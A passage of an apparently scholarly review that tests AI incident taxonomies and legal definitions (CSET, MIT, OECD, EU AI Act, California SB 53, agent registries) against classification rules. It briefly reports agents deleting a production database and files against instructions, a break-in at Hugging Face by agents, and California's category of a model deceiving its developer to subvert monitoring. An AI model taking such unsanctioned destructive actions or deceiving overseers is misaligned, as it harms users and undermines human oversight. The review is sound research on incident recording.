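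The table shows the answers to these questions for five lists from databases and researchers and for two legal definitions. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposed the most specialised of the five lists, for telecoms and power networks.

| List | One characteristic of division? | Values exclusive? | Main gap |
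|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm types | No, one value is a source of harm | Partly, for a single harm | Psychological and reputational harm are optional extras |
| MIT risk domains | No, they mix harms, actors, interactions and system faults | No | Injury and individuals' financial losses |
| AIAAIC harm fields (2024) | No, they mix who was harmed with what was lost | Partly, for a single harm | What individuals suffered |
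| OECD harm types | Nearly, but rights violations are a legal category | Partly, for a single harm | Harm that someone prevented |
| Agarwal and Nene's harm types | Nearly, with the same exception | Partly, for a single harm | Whether the harm occurred |
| EU "serious incident" | No, three outcomes and a breach of law | No | Near misses |
| California "critical safety incident" | No, it mixes mechanisms with outcomes | No | Theft of a model when nobody is hurt |

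### CSET: harms and sources of harm

CSET's researchers built their AI harm framework after a year of annotating about 100 AIID incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The direct link was missing when a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi, because the cause was that staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check.

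The framework first divides harm into tangible harm, which is material and observable, and intangible harm, which usually isn't. The tangible types are harm to physical health or safety, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, other property or the environment. The intangible types are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and infringement of privacy. Each group also has an "other" category, and users can add their own types, such as psychological harm.

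Hoffmann and Frase write that a harm is either tangible or intangible, never both. But a single incident can involve both kinds. In their example of an incident with several harms, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to look for welfare fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families of defrauding the childcare benefit system. The families lost their payments and many fell into debt, which are tangible harms. The model also counted a second nationality as a risk factor, and the resulting unequal treatment is an intangible harm. One harm can also cause another, as when psychological harm leads to medical bills, but the rule still holds if each harm has its own row in the database.

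The intangible types of harm overlap. The unequal treatment of immigrant families in the Dutch case is a single harm, but it could be classed as both differential treatment and a civil rights violation. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that discrimination can imply a rights violation, but they kept discrimination as a separate type because it was of special interest to them. The form that CSET's coders used for the AI Incident Database doesn't force a choice, because it has separate questions about rights violations, detrimental content and access to public services. Each question works as a small facet. An analyst who adds up the yes answers would still count the Dutch case more than once.

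"Detrimental content", which includes misinformation and hate speech, poses a different problem because it names a type of content rather than a kind of harm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. They explain that anyone can see the video but nobody can observe the harm, which could occur even if the child does not cry. By Will's test, the child's distress is a kind of harm, but the video is not. The same type of content can also lead to different harms. For example, misinformation about a bank can cost savers money, and misinformation about a mushroom can lead to someone being poisoned.

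The category is practical because news reports often quote the content but rarely document what it did to people. Hoffmann and Frase chose it partly because coders can assess it with reasonable certainty. Even when content seems harmful in itself, such as a sexual deepfake of a woman who never learns that it exists, the harm is the violation of her privacy or the damage to her reputation, which a list of harms can record directly. The content belongs in a facet for what the system produced, where users could still search for it and count it.

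CSET handles the difference between actual and potential harm better, because it assigns the same failure to different levels depending on the result. Suppose a self-driving car misses a red light because of the angle of the sun. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is an issue. CSET's coders apply these levels only to tangible harm, because news reports seldom contain enough detail to tell whether intangible harm occurred or only might have.

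The definition of a near miss is unsettled. Hoffmann and Frase limit the term to cases where "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention" prevented the harm. The Taiwanese romance scam qualifies if it was unusual for bank staff to step in, but perhaps not if they check every large transfer by an elderly customer. The AIID's rule, which depends on whether the safeguard was outside the AI system, is easier to apply to this case.

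CSET also requires tangible harm to affect a specific entity that someone could potentially identify, while intangible harm need only affect a group that can be described. One such group is people with names common among Black Americans, because Google searches for those names brought up more adverts for criminal record checks. The looser rule is sensible because discrimination often affects groups whose members nobody has listed. But it makes the test for intangible harm easier to meet, so the totals for the two kinds of harm are not directly comparable.

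Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents, less than a fifth of those the AIID now holds. CSET has since stopped annotating incidents.

### MIT: a map of the literature used to sort incidents

The MIT taxonomy began as a way to organise what people had written about AI risk. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted most of them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The descriptions of those subdomains show several characteristics of division:

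| Domain | What mainly defines it | Example of a subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination & toxicity | Harm and content | Unfair discrimination |
| 2. Privacy & security | Harm and system weakness | Security vulnerabilities |
| 3. Misinformation | Content | False or misleading information |
| 4. Malicious actors & misuse | Actor and intent | Fraud and scams |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use |
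| 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harm | Harm and its social causes | Governance failure |
| 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | System property | Lack of robustness |

In a deepfake investment scam, for example, a fake video of a famous investor leads a retired teacher to a chatbot that poses as a financial adviser. Over several weeks, the chatbot tells her whatever will persuade her to invest, and she transfers her savings. This case fits four domains, each of which describes a different aspect of it: a criminal ran the scam (domain 4), the content was false and tailored to her (domain 3), the chatbot exploited her trust in it (domain 5), and the system was capable of deception and persuasion (domain 7).

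Most coders would probably agree on this case. The description of the fraud subdomain includes impersonating a trusted person for financial benefit, while the subdomain for false information is limited to systems that spread it inadvertently. Coders would find it harder to agree on cases that don't involve a criminal. If a teenager grows dependent on a companion chatbot that then encourages self-harm, one coder might choose exposure to toxic content, which includes encouragement to act. Another might choose overreliance, which includes emotional dependence, and a third might choose lack of robustness.

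The list also has no subdomain specifically for an individual's financial loss or for physical injury, the most concrete facts of the two cases. The teacher's case counts as fraud whether she lost everything or the bank stopped the transfer. A car that hits a cyclist would probably go under lack of robustness, which describes the car's software and leaves out the cyclist's injuries.

The overlaps result from how the team built the taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues started from an earlier list of six risk areas for language models, tried to code their collection with it, and changed the list wherever risks did not fit. The most common misfits concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition or weak governance. The team added a seventh domain for system safety and failures to six that mostly described harms and uses. This method applies literary warrant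 with the kind of documentation Hjørland asked for, but the result shows that literary warrant alone does not produce a list divided by a single characteristic.

Slattery and colleagues state that the domains are not mutually exclusive. They wanted a common frame of reference for people who used different words for the same risk, and they suggest using the subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, because considering a risk twice takes only a few extra minutes, while missing it may lead to the release of a dangerous product. "Malicious actors" is also a reasonable heading, since many authors in this literature write about misuse as a topic. The criticism therefore applies mainly to using the taxonomy to count incidents. Even the totals for risks depend on the coders' judgment, because they placed each risk in the single category they thought most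 relevant. The team has not tested whether people outside it would choose the same categories.

The domains also overlap with MIT's other taxonomy, which classifies causes by entity, intent and timing. Almost any incident under "malicious actors" will also have the codes "human" and "intentional", because the domain's name already implies both. As with self-harm in the prison reports, the link would come from the codes themselves.

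Sidhu and colleagues list adapting risk taxonomies to incidents as an open problem. This is difficult partly because some risks rarely take the form of a single event. "Power centralization," for example, may be a serious long-term concern, but few news stories report it as a distinct incident.

The incident tracker makes up for much of this by rating 13 types of harm separately. The MIT AI Risk Initiative took ten of these from CSET and added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each type has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so the teacher's case can be rated high for financial loss and lower for psychological harm. However, "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. If no journalist asked how the teacher felt, her case gets the same psychological rating as that of someone who was barely upset. A separate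 value for "not reported" would fix this.

### AIAAIC and the infrastructure schema: who was harmed, and how

AIAAIC's harm fields combined victims with losses in one list. Agarwal and Nene copied the fields in September 2024, when only premium members could see the harm data. "External" harms were individual, societal or environmental. "Internal" harms had four values: strategic or reputational, operational, financial, and legal or regulatory. These internal values appear to describe damage to the organisation behind the system.

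The external values therefore record who or what was harmed, while the internal ones record what an organisation lost. The retired teacher's lost savings would go under "individual". If an airline has to compensate a passenger because its chatbot promised a refund, that cost would go under "financial". A search for financial harm would return the airline's case but not the teacher's. The division makes sense for a project that began with companies' reputational risk, but someone who wants to know how much money people lose to AI fraud needs separate facets for the harmed party and the type of harm.

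The "environmental" value also cannot distinguish pollution caused by running AI systems from pollution that follows a system's wrong decision, because it records only the type of harm. AIAAIC recorded smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application caused the smog, so it should not count as an AI incident. Whether or not it belongs in the repository, an analyst would want to separate it from cases where a system's wrong decision led to pollution.

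Agarwal and Nene's own schema has 30 fields, including one each for physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal and human rights harm. A coder can therefore record both injury and property damage without having to choose between them. But some of their examples fit two fields. "Infrastructure damage" is an example of physical harm, while damage to telecom towers is an example of property harm, so a collapsed mast could go in either field. Similarly, penalties for non-compliance are listed under economic harm, but fines for data protection breaches are listed under legal harm. Physical and property harm need clearer definitions. Economic and legal harm overlap because the schema mixes what the company lost, which is money, with why the company lost it.

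Agarwal and Nene also propose a taxonomy with five facets: incident type, affected system, severity, cause of failure and type of harm. Its structure is close to what the library rules recommend, and terms such as "base station disruptions" would mean more to a network engineer than general ones. But "incident type" includes both "network disruption" (for example, power grid failures) and "predictive maintenance failure" (for example, unpredicted power outages). If maintenance software misses a failing transformer and a town loses power, the blackout fits both values. The software's mistake also fits "predictive maintenance error" under cause of failure, so it appears in two facets. Agarwal and Nene do not report coding any incidents with the taxonomy, which might have exposed these overlaps.

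### The OECD's reporting framework and its monitor

The OECD comes closest to a faceted scheme. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started from 88 criteria in four sources: the AIID and the OECD's incident monitor, product recalls portal and scheme for classifying AI systems. It kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to cover other essential information.

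Suppose a hospital's accounts department uses AI to spot false invoices, and the tool wrongly flags a small supplier, which then goes unpaid. The framework has separate fields for industry (health), business function (accounting), task (anomaly detection) and the system's autonomy, so an analyst can group the case with other hospital incidents, accounting incidents or failures of anomaly detection. For industries, the framework uses a United Nations standard, which lets analysts compare incidents with economic statistics.

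Perset and colleagues also want the monitor's entries tagged with the framework's criteria, which would let users filter on all of these dimensions. But several of the lists inside the fields need correcting.

The severity list has five values: "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster". It combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been, and it has no value for harm that someone prevented. The framework also lets people select several values, so a record could be both a hazard and a disaster. The values in the monitor's severity field are "hazard", "injury" and "death". These mostly concern physical harm, so they can't show whether the retired teacher lost fifty dollars or her life savings.

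The other harm types describe what was damaged, such as someone's health, reputation or property, but "human or fundamental rights" describes the rule that someone broke. If an employer's recruitment system rejects a woman because of her sex, the same rejection deprives her of income and violates her rights. With a separate facet for the right at issue, coders could record both without counting two harms.

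The framework has a separate question on rights, but it also lists rights as a harm type. A person filing a report can therefore tick rights in the list and leave the later question blank. Critical infrastructure also appears twice. Software could compare the answers and flag contradictions, but removing the duplicates would be simpler.

The list of affected stakeholders includes consumers, children, workers, trade unions, businesses and the general public. It mixes age, economic role and type of organisation, a mistake also found in Foskett's safety scheme. A 15-year-old who pays for a chatbot subscription, for example, is both a child and a consumer. Another field records the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system. Because this merges the two roles, the record of the hospital's invoice tool would not show whether the hospital had built the tool or bought it.

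Newer systems also fit the task list badly. It lists "interaction support/chatbots", "content generation" and "reasoning with knowledge structures/planning" as separate tasks, but many current chatbots do all three. The list would work better if coders recorded only the task in which the failure occurred. They would record content generation, for example, if a chatbot invented a court case while drafting a legal brief.

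Autonomy is a better list because its values form a scale, from systems that only support a human to systems that act without one. The OECD framework uses the maximum level, so a system with several modes still gets a single value. Comparing that value with CSET's coding takes care, because the OECD has four levels and CSET has three. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, level 1 is also the most autonomous and level 3 the least. Merging the two datasets by level number could group self-driving cars with tools that only make suggestions.

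Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. They include harm type and severity but not the date, country, industry or affected stakeholders. A short form is more likely to attract reports from the public, and authorities can make more fields mandatory. By default, though, a comparison of harm types between industries would cover only the reports whose submitters chose to name an industry.

### The EU's "serious incident"

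A legal definition has a different job, because one matching item is enough to trigger a duty to report. Overlap between the items does no damage until someone tries to count by item. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- (a) someone's death or serious harm to their health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
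- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Three of these are outcomes, while the infringement is a breach of law. It is also the only one defined without the word "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adds a severity threshold, so an infringement must be reported only if it significantly interferes with rights on a large scale. A credit model that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods would qualify, but a single unfair rejection probably wouldn't.

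The deadlines only partly match the four items. A provider has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other cases. Death and serious injury share an item but have different deadlines. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", roughly one that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If a disruption of critical infrastructure also kills someone, the provider has to meet the two-day deadline.

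Whether damage is irreversible is a separate judgement from whether it is serious. In the draft's examples of irreversible damage, something must be physically rebuilt or essential records are permanently lost. A ten-hour blackout that engineers fully repair may be serious without being irreversible. Because providers may not know within two days whether damage is irreversible, the Commission tells them to file an initial report and complete it later.

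The exemptions matter even more for anyone using these reports as statistics. According to the draft, the duty does not apply to AI built into cars and aircraft, which have their own rules. For medical devices, providers report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI that helps run power, water and road networks, because other laws already require reports from them. A car's AI could injure a cyclist, or an X-ray tool could miss a fatal pneumonia, and no one would have to report it under this article. A register of serious incidents might therefore show few deaths from medical AI even if there were many.

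The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice that accompanied the draft, gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. Legislators have since postponed the deadline for one large group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, the journalist Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Many of the expected reports may therefore be delayed. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but may not cover future incidents.

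### California's "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which has four items:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
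3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first and third items combine a mechanism with an outcome. The second requires harm from a catastrophic risk, by any mechanism, and the fourth requires a mechanism and an increase in risk but no harm. If a model deceived its developer, escaped control and killed many people, the case could fit the last three items. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the first item would not apply, and the developer would have to report the theft only if another item applied.

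The mixture is sensible because legislators wanted to hear about some dangers before anyone was hurt, and a list of outcomes cannot include a danger that has not yet caused harm. But an analyst could not tell from the number of critical safety incidents how many people AI systems had injured or how often developers had lost control of a model.

### What a database must record to answer both laws

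A database could store "serious incident" as a value, but it would be better to store the facts that the legal tests depend on:

| Legal question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Does the EU reporting duty apply? | The system's use, the product it is part of, and any other reporting law that applies |
| Which EU deadline applies? | Each harm's type and severity, with death separate from injury |
| Was the disruption irreversible? | Whether anyone can restore the service or data, and how |
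| Was a rights infringement large or widespread? | The right at issue, the number of people affected, their countries, and the home countries of the provider and deployer |
| Has the EU deadline passed? | The date on which the provider learned of the incident |
| Which item of California's definition applies? | What happened to the model, what harm followed, and whether the model was in a test |
| Does California's 24-hour limit apply instead of its usual 15 days? | Whether there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

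Press-based databases can record some of these facts, such as deaths and countries. They can rarely record when a provider first learned of an incident, or whether a model's deception happened during a test. Those fields will usually be marked "unknown" until a regulator or company publishes more.

Software can then work out the legal label from the facts and store it with the version of the law it used. This helps when a legal definition changes, as it did in New York. Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Legislators later replaced that definition with California's. An editor who had recorded only the old label would have to reopen every case to apply the new definition. Recording the number of people hurt, the cost and what the model did would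 avoid this.

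## Cause and failure categories for AI incidents, tested against the rules

Two incidents can do the same harm for unrelated reasons, so a database also needs categories for what went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues group the main AI taxonomies by whether they classify the harm or why the incident occurred. But "why" has several possible answers, and many schemes use the word "failure" for all of them. Suppose a hospital's triage software gives a low priority to a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "Failure" could refer to any of these:

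| Dimension | Question | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | What could people see the system do wrong? | It gave a very ill patient a low score |
| Mechanism | What technical process produced the symptom? | The model had learned from too few sepsis patients without a fever |
| Organisational cause | What did the organisations responsible decide or neglect? | The hospital skipped a planned trial on its own patients |
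| Context | Under what conditions did it happen? | It was a night shift, and nobody was reviewing the scores |

All four answers can be true of the same patient, so a single list that mixes them produces cross-classification. The observed problem and its cause need separate fields, as in IMDRF's device codes.

### Goals, Methods and Failures

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), the AIID's taxonomy of technical causes. GMF has three linked lists. The first covers what the system was for, such as translation. The second covers how its makers built it, for example with a transformer. The third covers the technical reasons it failed, such as concept drift, where the world changes after training and the patterns the model learned no longer hold.

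Coders mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it probable. They also attach the passages that support the label and can explain their reasoning in a comment. They work in a fixed order:

1. Take the system's goal from the reports, which nearly always state it.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see which methods coders assigned to them.
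3. Choose likely methods for the new incident, using the reports, those earlier incidents and general technical knowledge.
4. Look up earlier incidents that share the method, and use their failure causes to help choose likely ones for the new incident.

By November 2022, Pittaras and McGregor had labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, and 51% of the labels were only "potential". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that 188 of about 750 incidents had been labelled by September 2024. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 1,366 incidents in the database in March 2026 and calls its taxonomy labels "underused". If coders added no GMF labels after September 2024, coverage would have fallen from about 25% to 14%.

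The three lists separate purpose, construction and failure, which is a sound division into facets. The values inside them are less consistent. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows the most common ones:

| List | Some common values | What the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Autonomous driving, face recognition, chatbot | Tasks and a type of product |
| Methods and technologies | Visual object detection, image segmentation, convolutional neural network, transformer | Subtasks and model designs |
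| Failure causes | Limited dataset, generalization failure, lack of transparency, misinformation generation hazard | Training data, mechanisms, a property of the system and a symptom |

A self-driving car may use a convolutional neural network, a common design for processing images, to detect objects. The car gets two labels from the methods list, one for the component's task and one for its design. Separate lists for subtasks and model designs would let an analyst find which designs engineers use for object detection.

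The mixture in the third list may also explain part of the average of 3.78 causes. A small dataset can leave some groups under-represented, and a model trained on it may then perform badly for those groups. A coder could label this as "limited dataset", "distributional bias" and "generalization failure", although these are three steps in one chain. Another incident might have three labels because three unrelated things went wrong. The labels alone don't distinguish the two cases, but recording which cause led to which would.

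The "known" and "potential" labels are the best part of the design, because they let coders record an educated guess without presenting it as a fact. But leaving out the guesses can skew an analysis. "Transformer" is a potential technology in 33 incidents but isn't among the five most common known technologies, so it can be a known one in at most 26. Dropping the potential labels would remove more than half of the transformer labels, but less than a quarter of those for visual object detection (22 of 96). Older vision systems would then look more prominent because reporters and coders were surer about how they worked.

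GMF also has no fixed set of terms, so coders can add terms when a new technology or type of failure appears. This keeps incidents from piling up under "other", but it makes comparisons over time harder. If coders add a term in 2025, its absence from an incident coded in 2023 doesn't mean that it didn't apply. Each record would need the date it was coded, and each term the date it was added.

### Correlations that come from the coding order

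In Pittaras and McGregor's scheme, coders choose an incident's methods based on the content of the reports, the goal, the methods in similar past incidents and technical knowledge. They then choose the failure causes based on the reports, the goal, the methods they just chose, the failure causes in similar past incidents and technical knowledge. Because the goal influences both choices, an analyst who later finds that certain goals go with certain causes may be rediscovering the coders' assumptions.

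An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose skewed training data contributes to half of all face recognition failures. Coders start with ten well-documented cases, and by chance eight involve skewed data. They then code another 100. The reports on 20 of these establish whether skewed data contributed, and it did in 10. The reports on the other 80 contain nothing about the cause, so the coders rely on past cases and choose skewed data every time. The database links 98 of 110 face recognition incidents to skewed data, or 89%, when the true figure is 50%.

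Real coders would do better than this because they also use the details of each incident. If they marked their guesses as "potential", an analyst could exclude those and get 18 out of 30, or 60%. But many reports offer few details. *Lessons for Editors* notes that reports of accidents involving the same model of automated vehicle often contain no technical details to distinguish them. Coders can then easily assign a cause established for one crash to the others. Pittaras and McGregor also suggest training software on the labels to recommend new ones, which could repeat this pattern much faster.

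Past incidents are still a sensible place to look for possible causes. A developer whose translation system has failed would want to know why others failed, and a wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to rule it out. For statistics, coders should fill in each facet from the reports before they see any suggestions, and the database should store inferred values separately. The "potential" label only partly does this, because it covers both causes that an expert inferred from details of the incident and causes borrowed from similar cases.

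### One entity, one intent, one time

MIT's causal taxonomy has three short facets: which entity caused the risk (AI or human), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each has a single characteristic of division and an "other" value. On paper, this is the cleanest of the cause schemes. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows how coders have used it on 988 incidents:

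| Facet | Most common value | Second value | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment: 958 | Pre-deployment: 22 | 8 |

The timing facet separates very few incidents, since 97% have the same value. Most events enter the database because a system in use harmed someone. The facet would be more informative if it recorded when the fault arose, but its definition doesn't specify whether to use the time of the fault or the time of the harm. The definition includes coding errors made before release as an example of a pre-deployment risk. If such an error makes a delivery robot hit a pedestrian a year later, the fault arose before deployment but the harm occurred after it.

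The entity facet has a harder problem because coders must name one "main cause". By its definition, "AI" covers decisions or actions by the system, and "human" covers actions such as choosing poor training data. Suppose a recruitment model rejects qualified women because its developers trained it on the records of a mostly male workforce. The model made the decisions and people chose the data, so the case fits both values, but the coder can record only one of them.

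Only eight incidents have the entity "other", which covers ambiguous cases and those where neither a person nor an AI system was the main cause. Mixed cases may be more common than that, because coders may have chosen the more prominent side. The intent facet's "other" also combines outcomes whose intent is unclear with those that could be either intentional or unintentional. "Unknown", "both" and "neither" should be separate answers.

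At least 127 incidents must be coded as both "AI" and "intentional". The totals include 416 intentional incidents but only 281 with a human as the main cause, so at least 135 intentional incidents have a different entity, and at most eight of those can be "other". An incident coded as both "AI" and "intentional" could be one where a system pursued a goal of its own, where a developer deliberately programmed it to deceive, or where someone used it to commit fraud and the coder considered the system the main cause. An analyst can't separate these very different events using the three facets.

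The difficulty is again the unit of classification, because intent belongs to a person's act rather than to the incident as a whole. In the deepfake investment scam that cost a retired teacher her savings, the criminal intended the loss, the company whose chatbot the criminal used presumably did not, and the bank that let the payment through did not either. With one row for each actor's contribution, a coder can record who acted, what they did, when, and whether they intended the result. Incidents with at least one intentional contribution are then easy to count.

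### Causes that repeat the incident

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classifies 202 privacy and ethics incidents that AIAAIC recorded for 2023 and 2024. The study has separate fields for incident type, cause, responsible entity, source of disclosure and consequence, and a single incident can have several causes. It sorts the causes into five groups:

| Group | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
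| Organisational | 117 (58%) | No informed consent |
| Human | 69 (34%) | Over-trusting AI |
| Technical | 25 (12%) | Hallucination or malfunction |
| Developer | 10 (5%) | A problematic function built into the product |
| Governmental | 8 (4%) | A legal loophole |

The sample consists of privacy and ethics cases, so organisational causes are probably more common in it than among, say, car crashes. Even so, a purely technical list would leave out many of the causes recorded. The study also distinguishes a system's error from a person's decision to trust it. In one case, facial recognition software mistook a shopper for a banned shoplifter, and staff made her leave although she had shown three forms of photo identification. The software's mistake is a "malfunction" and the staff's reliance on it is "over-trusting AI", so a better model would fix only the malfunction.

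Several of the causes, however, mostly repeat the incident type. The main cause of "unclear user agreements and policy statements" is "vague policy information", and the main cause of using people's data for AI training without permission is a lack of informed consent. As with self-harm in the prison reports, a strong link between type and cause would come from the overlap between the codes, and it would not explain why a company wrote a vague policy or failed to ask for consent.

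Other values are judgements or reactions. "Legal non-compliance", like the OECD's rights category, names a broken rule. "Poor business ethics" requires evidence about motives, which news reports seldom contain. "Lack of trust on AI" covers cases such as the opposition of over 56,000 South Korean parents to AI-powered textbooks. The parents were reacting to the plan, so their opposition can be the cause only if the incident is the plan's delay. The list of responsible entities also includes "user misinterpretation", which is something a user does, not an entity.

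Li, Bickersteth and colleagues used 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents to build a taxonomy of failures, then mapped the failures to the harms associated with them. Such a mapping can be informative as long as coders identify each failure without using the harm as evidence for it.

### Where in the system a failure starts

Many AI products combine several components. A customer-service assistant might search a company's documents, pass the results to a language model and then issue a refund through another program. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents in such systems and sorted them by the component boundary where the failure originated:

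| Category | Incidents | Example of a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding documents) | 38 | Out-of-date search index |
| Generation (writing the answer) | 31 | Hallucination under noisy context |
| Tools (using other programs) | 29 | One slow program holds up the rest |
| Orchestration (deciding what runs next) | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration (passing data between parts) | 24 | Wrong data type |

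The five counts add up to 150, so each incident has one category. The categories use a single characteristic of division, where the failure started, so engineers can see which component to examine. This characteristic is also close to a mechanism facet, because Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented root-cause analysis.

Even with that evidence, the origin can be hard to determine. In one company, an automatic update changed how the system indexed documents but not how it encoded users' questions. For nine days, the search returned irrelevant documents and the language model wrote fluent but wrong answers from them. Retrieval is clearly the origin here, but Paul and Nandy also file "hallucination under noisy context" under generation, although they report that generation failures frequently stem from poor retrieval. An incident in which the retrieved text was noisy because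 the index was out of date would fit both categories. Coders need a rule for how far back to trace the chain of causes, such as stopping at the earliest component that did not work as its designers intended.

Paul and Nandy handle another kind of overlap better. They found that 51% of incidents involved silent degradation, where the system kept passing its health checks while giving wrong results, and that in 34% a failure grew as it spread through other components. They recorded these as patterns that cut across the five categories. A failure in any component can go unnoticed or spread, so detection and spread work as separate facets. The taxonomy excludes organisational failures, so the record of the faulty update would not show whether anyone should have tested it.

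In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) proposes seven dimensions: failure class, sub-class, severity, detectability, blast radius (how many people the failure affects), mean time to detection and failure budget class (how many failures are acceptable for this use). Two of these overlap with others. Sub-class only adds detail to failure class, and mean time to detection gives in hours much of the same information that detectability gives as "immediate", "delayed" or "silent". The scheme has about five independent dimensions, which is still more than most schemes have.

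The failure classes are model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operational. Bajaj assigns each to a layer of the system so that the right team can deal with it. Safety and compliance is the exception in practice because it is defined by its result, an output that breaks a law or policy and creates a legal, reputational or other risk beyond the immediate user. A drifting model, a faulty integration or a missing procedure could each cause such an output.

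The scheme also has a built-in correlation between class and detectability. All five real incidents in the evaluation class were silent, but Bajaj defines that class as a breakdown of the measurements that should have detected the problem, so a table of class against detectability would reflect the definition. The operational class has no documented public case, because all six of its examples are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company experience. A public database may have little use for such a class, though companies may need it internally.

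### Who acted, and what people could still do

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as sending emails or changing files, instead of only producing text. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving agents, with separate fields for causal role, disclosure class, mechanism and outcome. The causal role has four values: the agent acted (380 records), the AI system was the target (69), a person acted on its output (36), or someone only elicited a response (2). These values are more precise than MIT's choice between "AI" and "human", especially when a person carries out a system's bad advice.

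Kumar and colleagues flagged the causal role as debatable in 113 records, or 23%. Their question and cases differ from MIT's, so the rates are not directly comparable. But the flag lets coders choose a value and still record their doubt, and an analyst can then check whether a result changes without the doubtful cases.

The disclosure class is supposed to show how an event became public. Its values are "in the wild", "responsible disclosure", "research demonstration" and "safety failure", and the last applies only when there was no adversary. The list therefore mixes the route to publication with the presence of an adversary. Suppose a researcher notices that an agent deletes files without provocation and privately tells the company, which later publishes the problem. Both "responsible disclosure" and "safety failure" fit, so coders have to decide which value to use. The registry's list of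 triggers also has a value for autonomous action without an adversary, so the same fact can appear in two fields. A separate yes-or-no field for whether there was an adversary would be simpler.

Even a specialist registry lacks much of the technical information. The sources contain no information about what happened with safeguards in 390 of the 487 records, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every one. Kumar and colleagues leave such fields out of their analysis. They assign some security codes by rules based on other fields, and 175 records have codes from those rules alone. Any link between the codes and those other fields could come from the rules, so they use the codes for search and for checking test coverage, not for estimating how common each mechanism is.

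Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, explicitly require the unit of classification to be what happened between an agent and the people who used or encountered it, rather than what the system produced or what followed. From 695 incidents they derived 12 failure modes in three stages: during the interaction, when something has gone wrong, and over time. The modes include "limited visibility", where users cannot tell what the agent is doing, and "no effective repair", where they cannot undo what it has done.

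The modes are not mutually exclusive. Their counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident, which is reasonable because one incident can contain several breakdowns. For example, a user may fail to see that an agent is deleting photographs, try too late to stop it, and then be unable to recover them. If each breakdown had its own row, coders could also record their order.

Some breakdowns would still fit more than one mode. Wang and colleagues illustrate "insufficient control" with a coding agent that deleted a production database despite an instruction to change nothing. The case also fits "boundary violation", since the agent did more than the user had asked. Another mode, "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency", seems to break their own rule about the unit, because a user's growing dependence on a chatbot results from many interactions and may itself be the harm.

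Autonomy is a separate dimension in this scheme. Coders marked it as high if the agent took the lead and low if a person was involved in each of its contributions. They based this on the roles people had when the failure happened. All 12 modes occurred at both levels. Kumar and colleagues likewise code the autonomy shown in the event rather than the autonomy promised in the product's marketing. The OECD's maximum-level rule, by contrast, could make a car look fully autonomous even if its driver was steering when it crashed.

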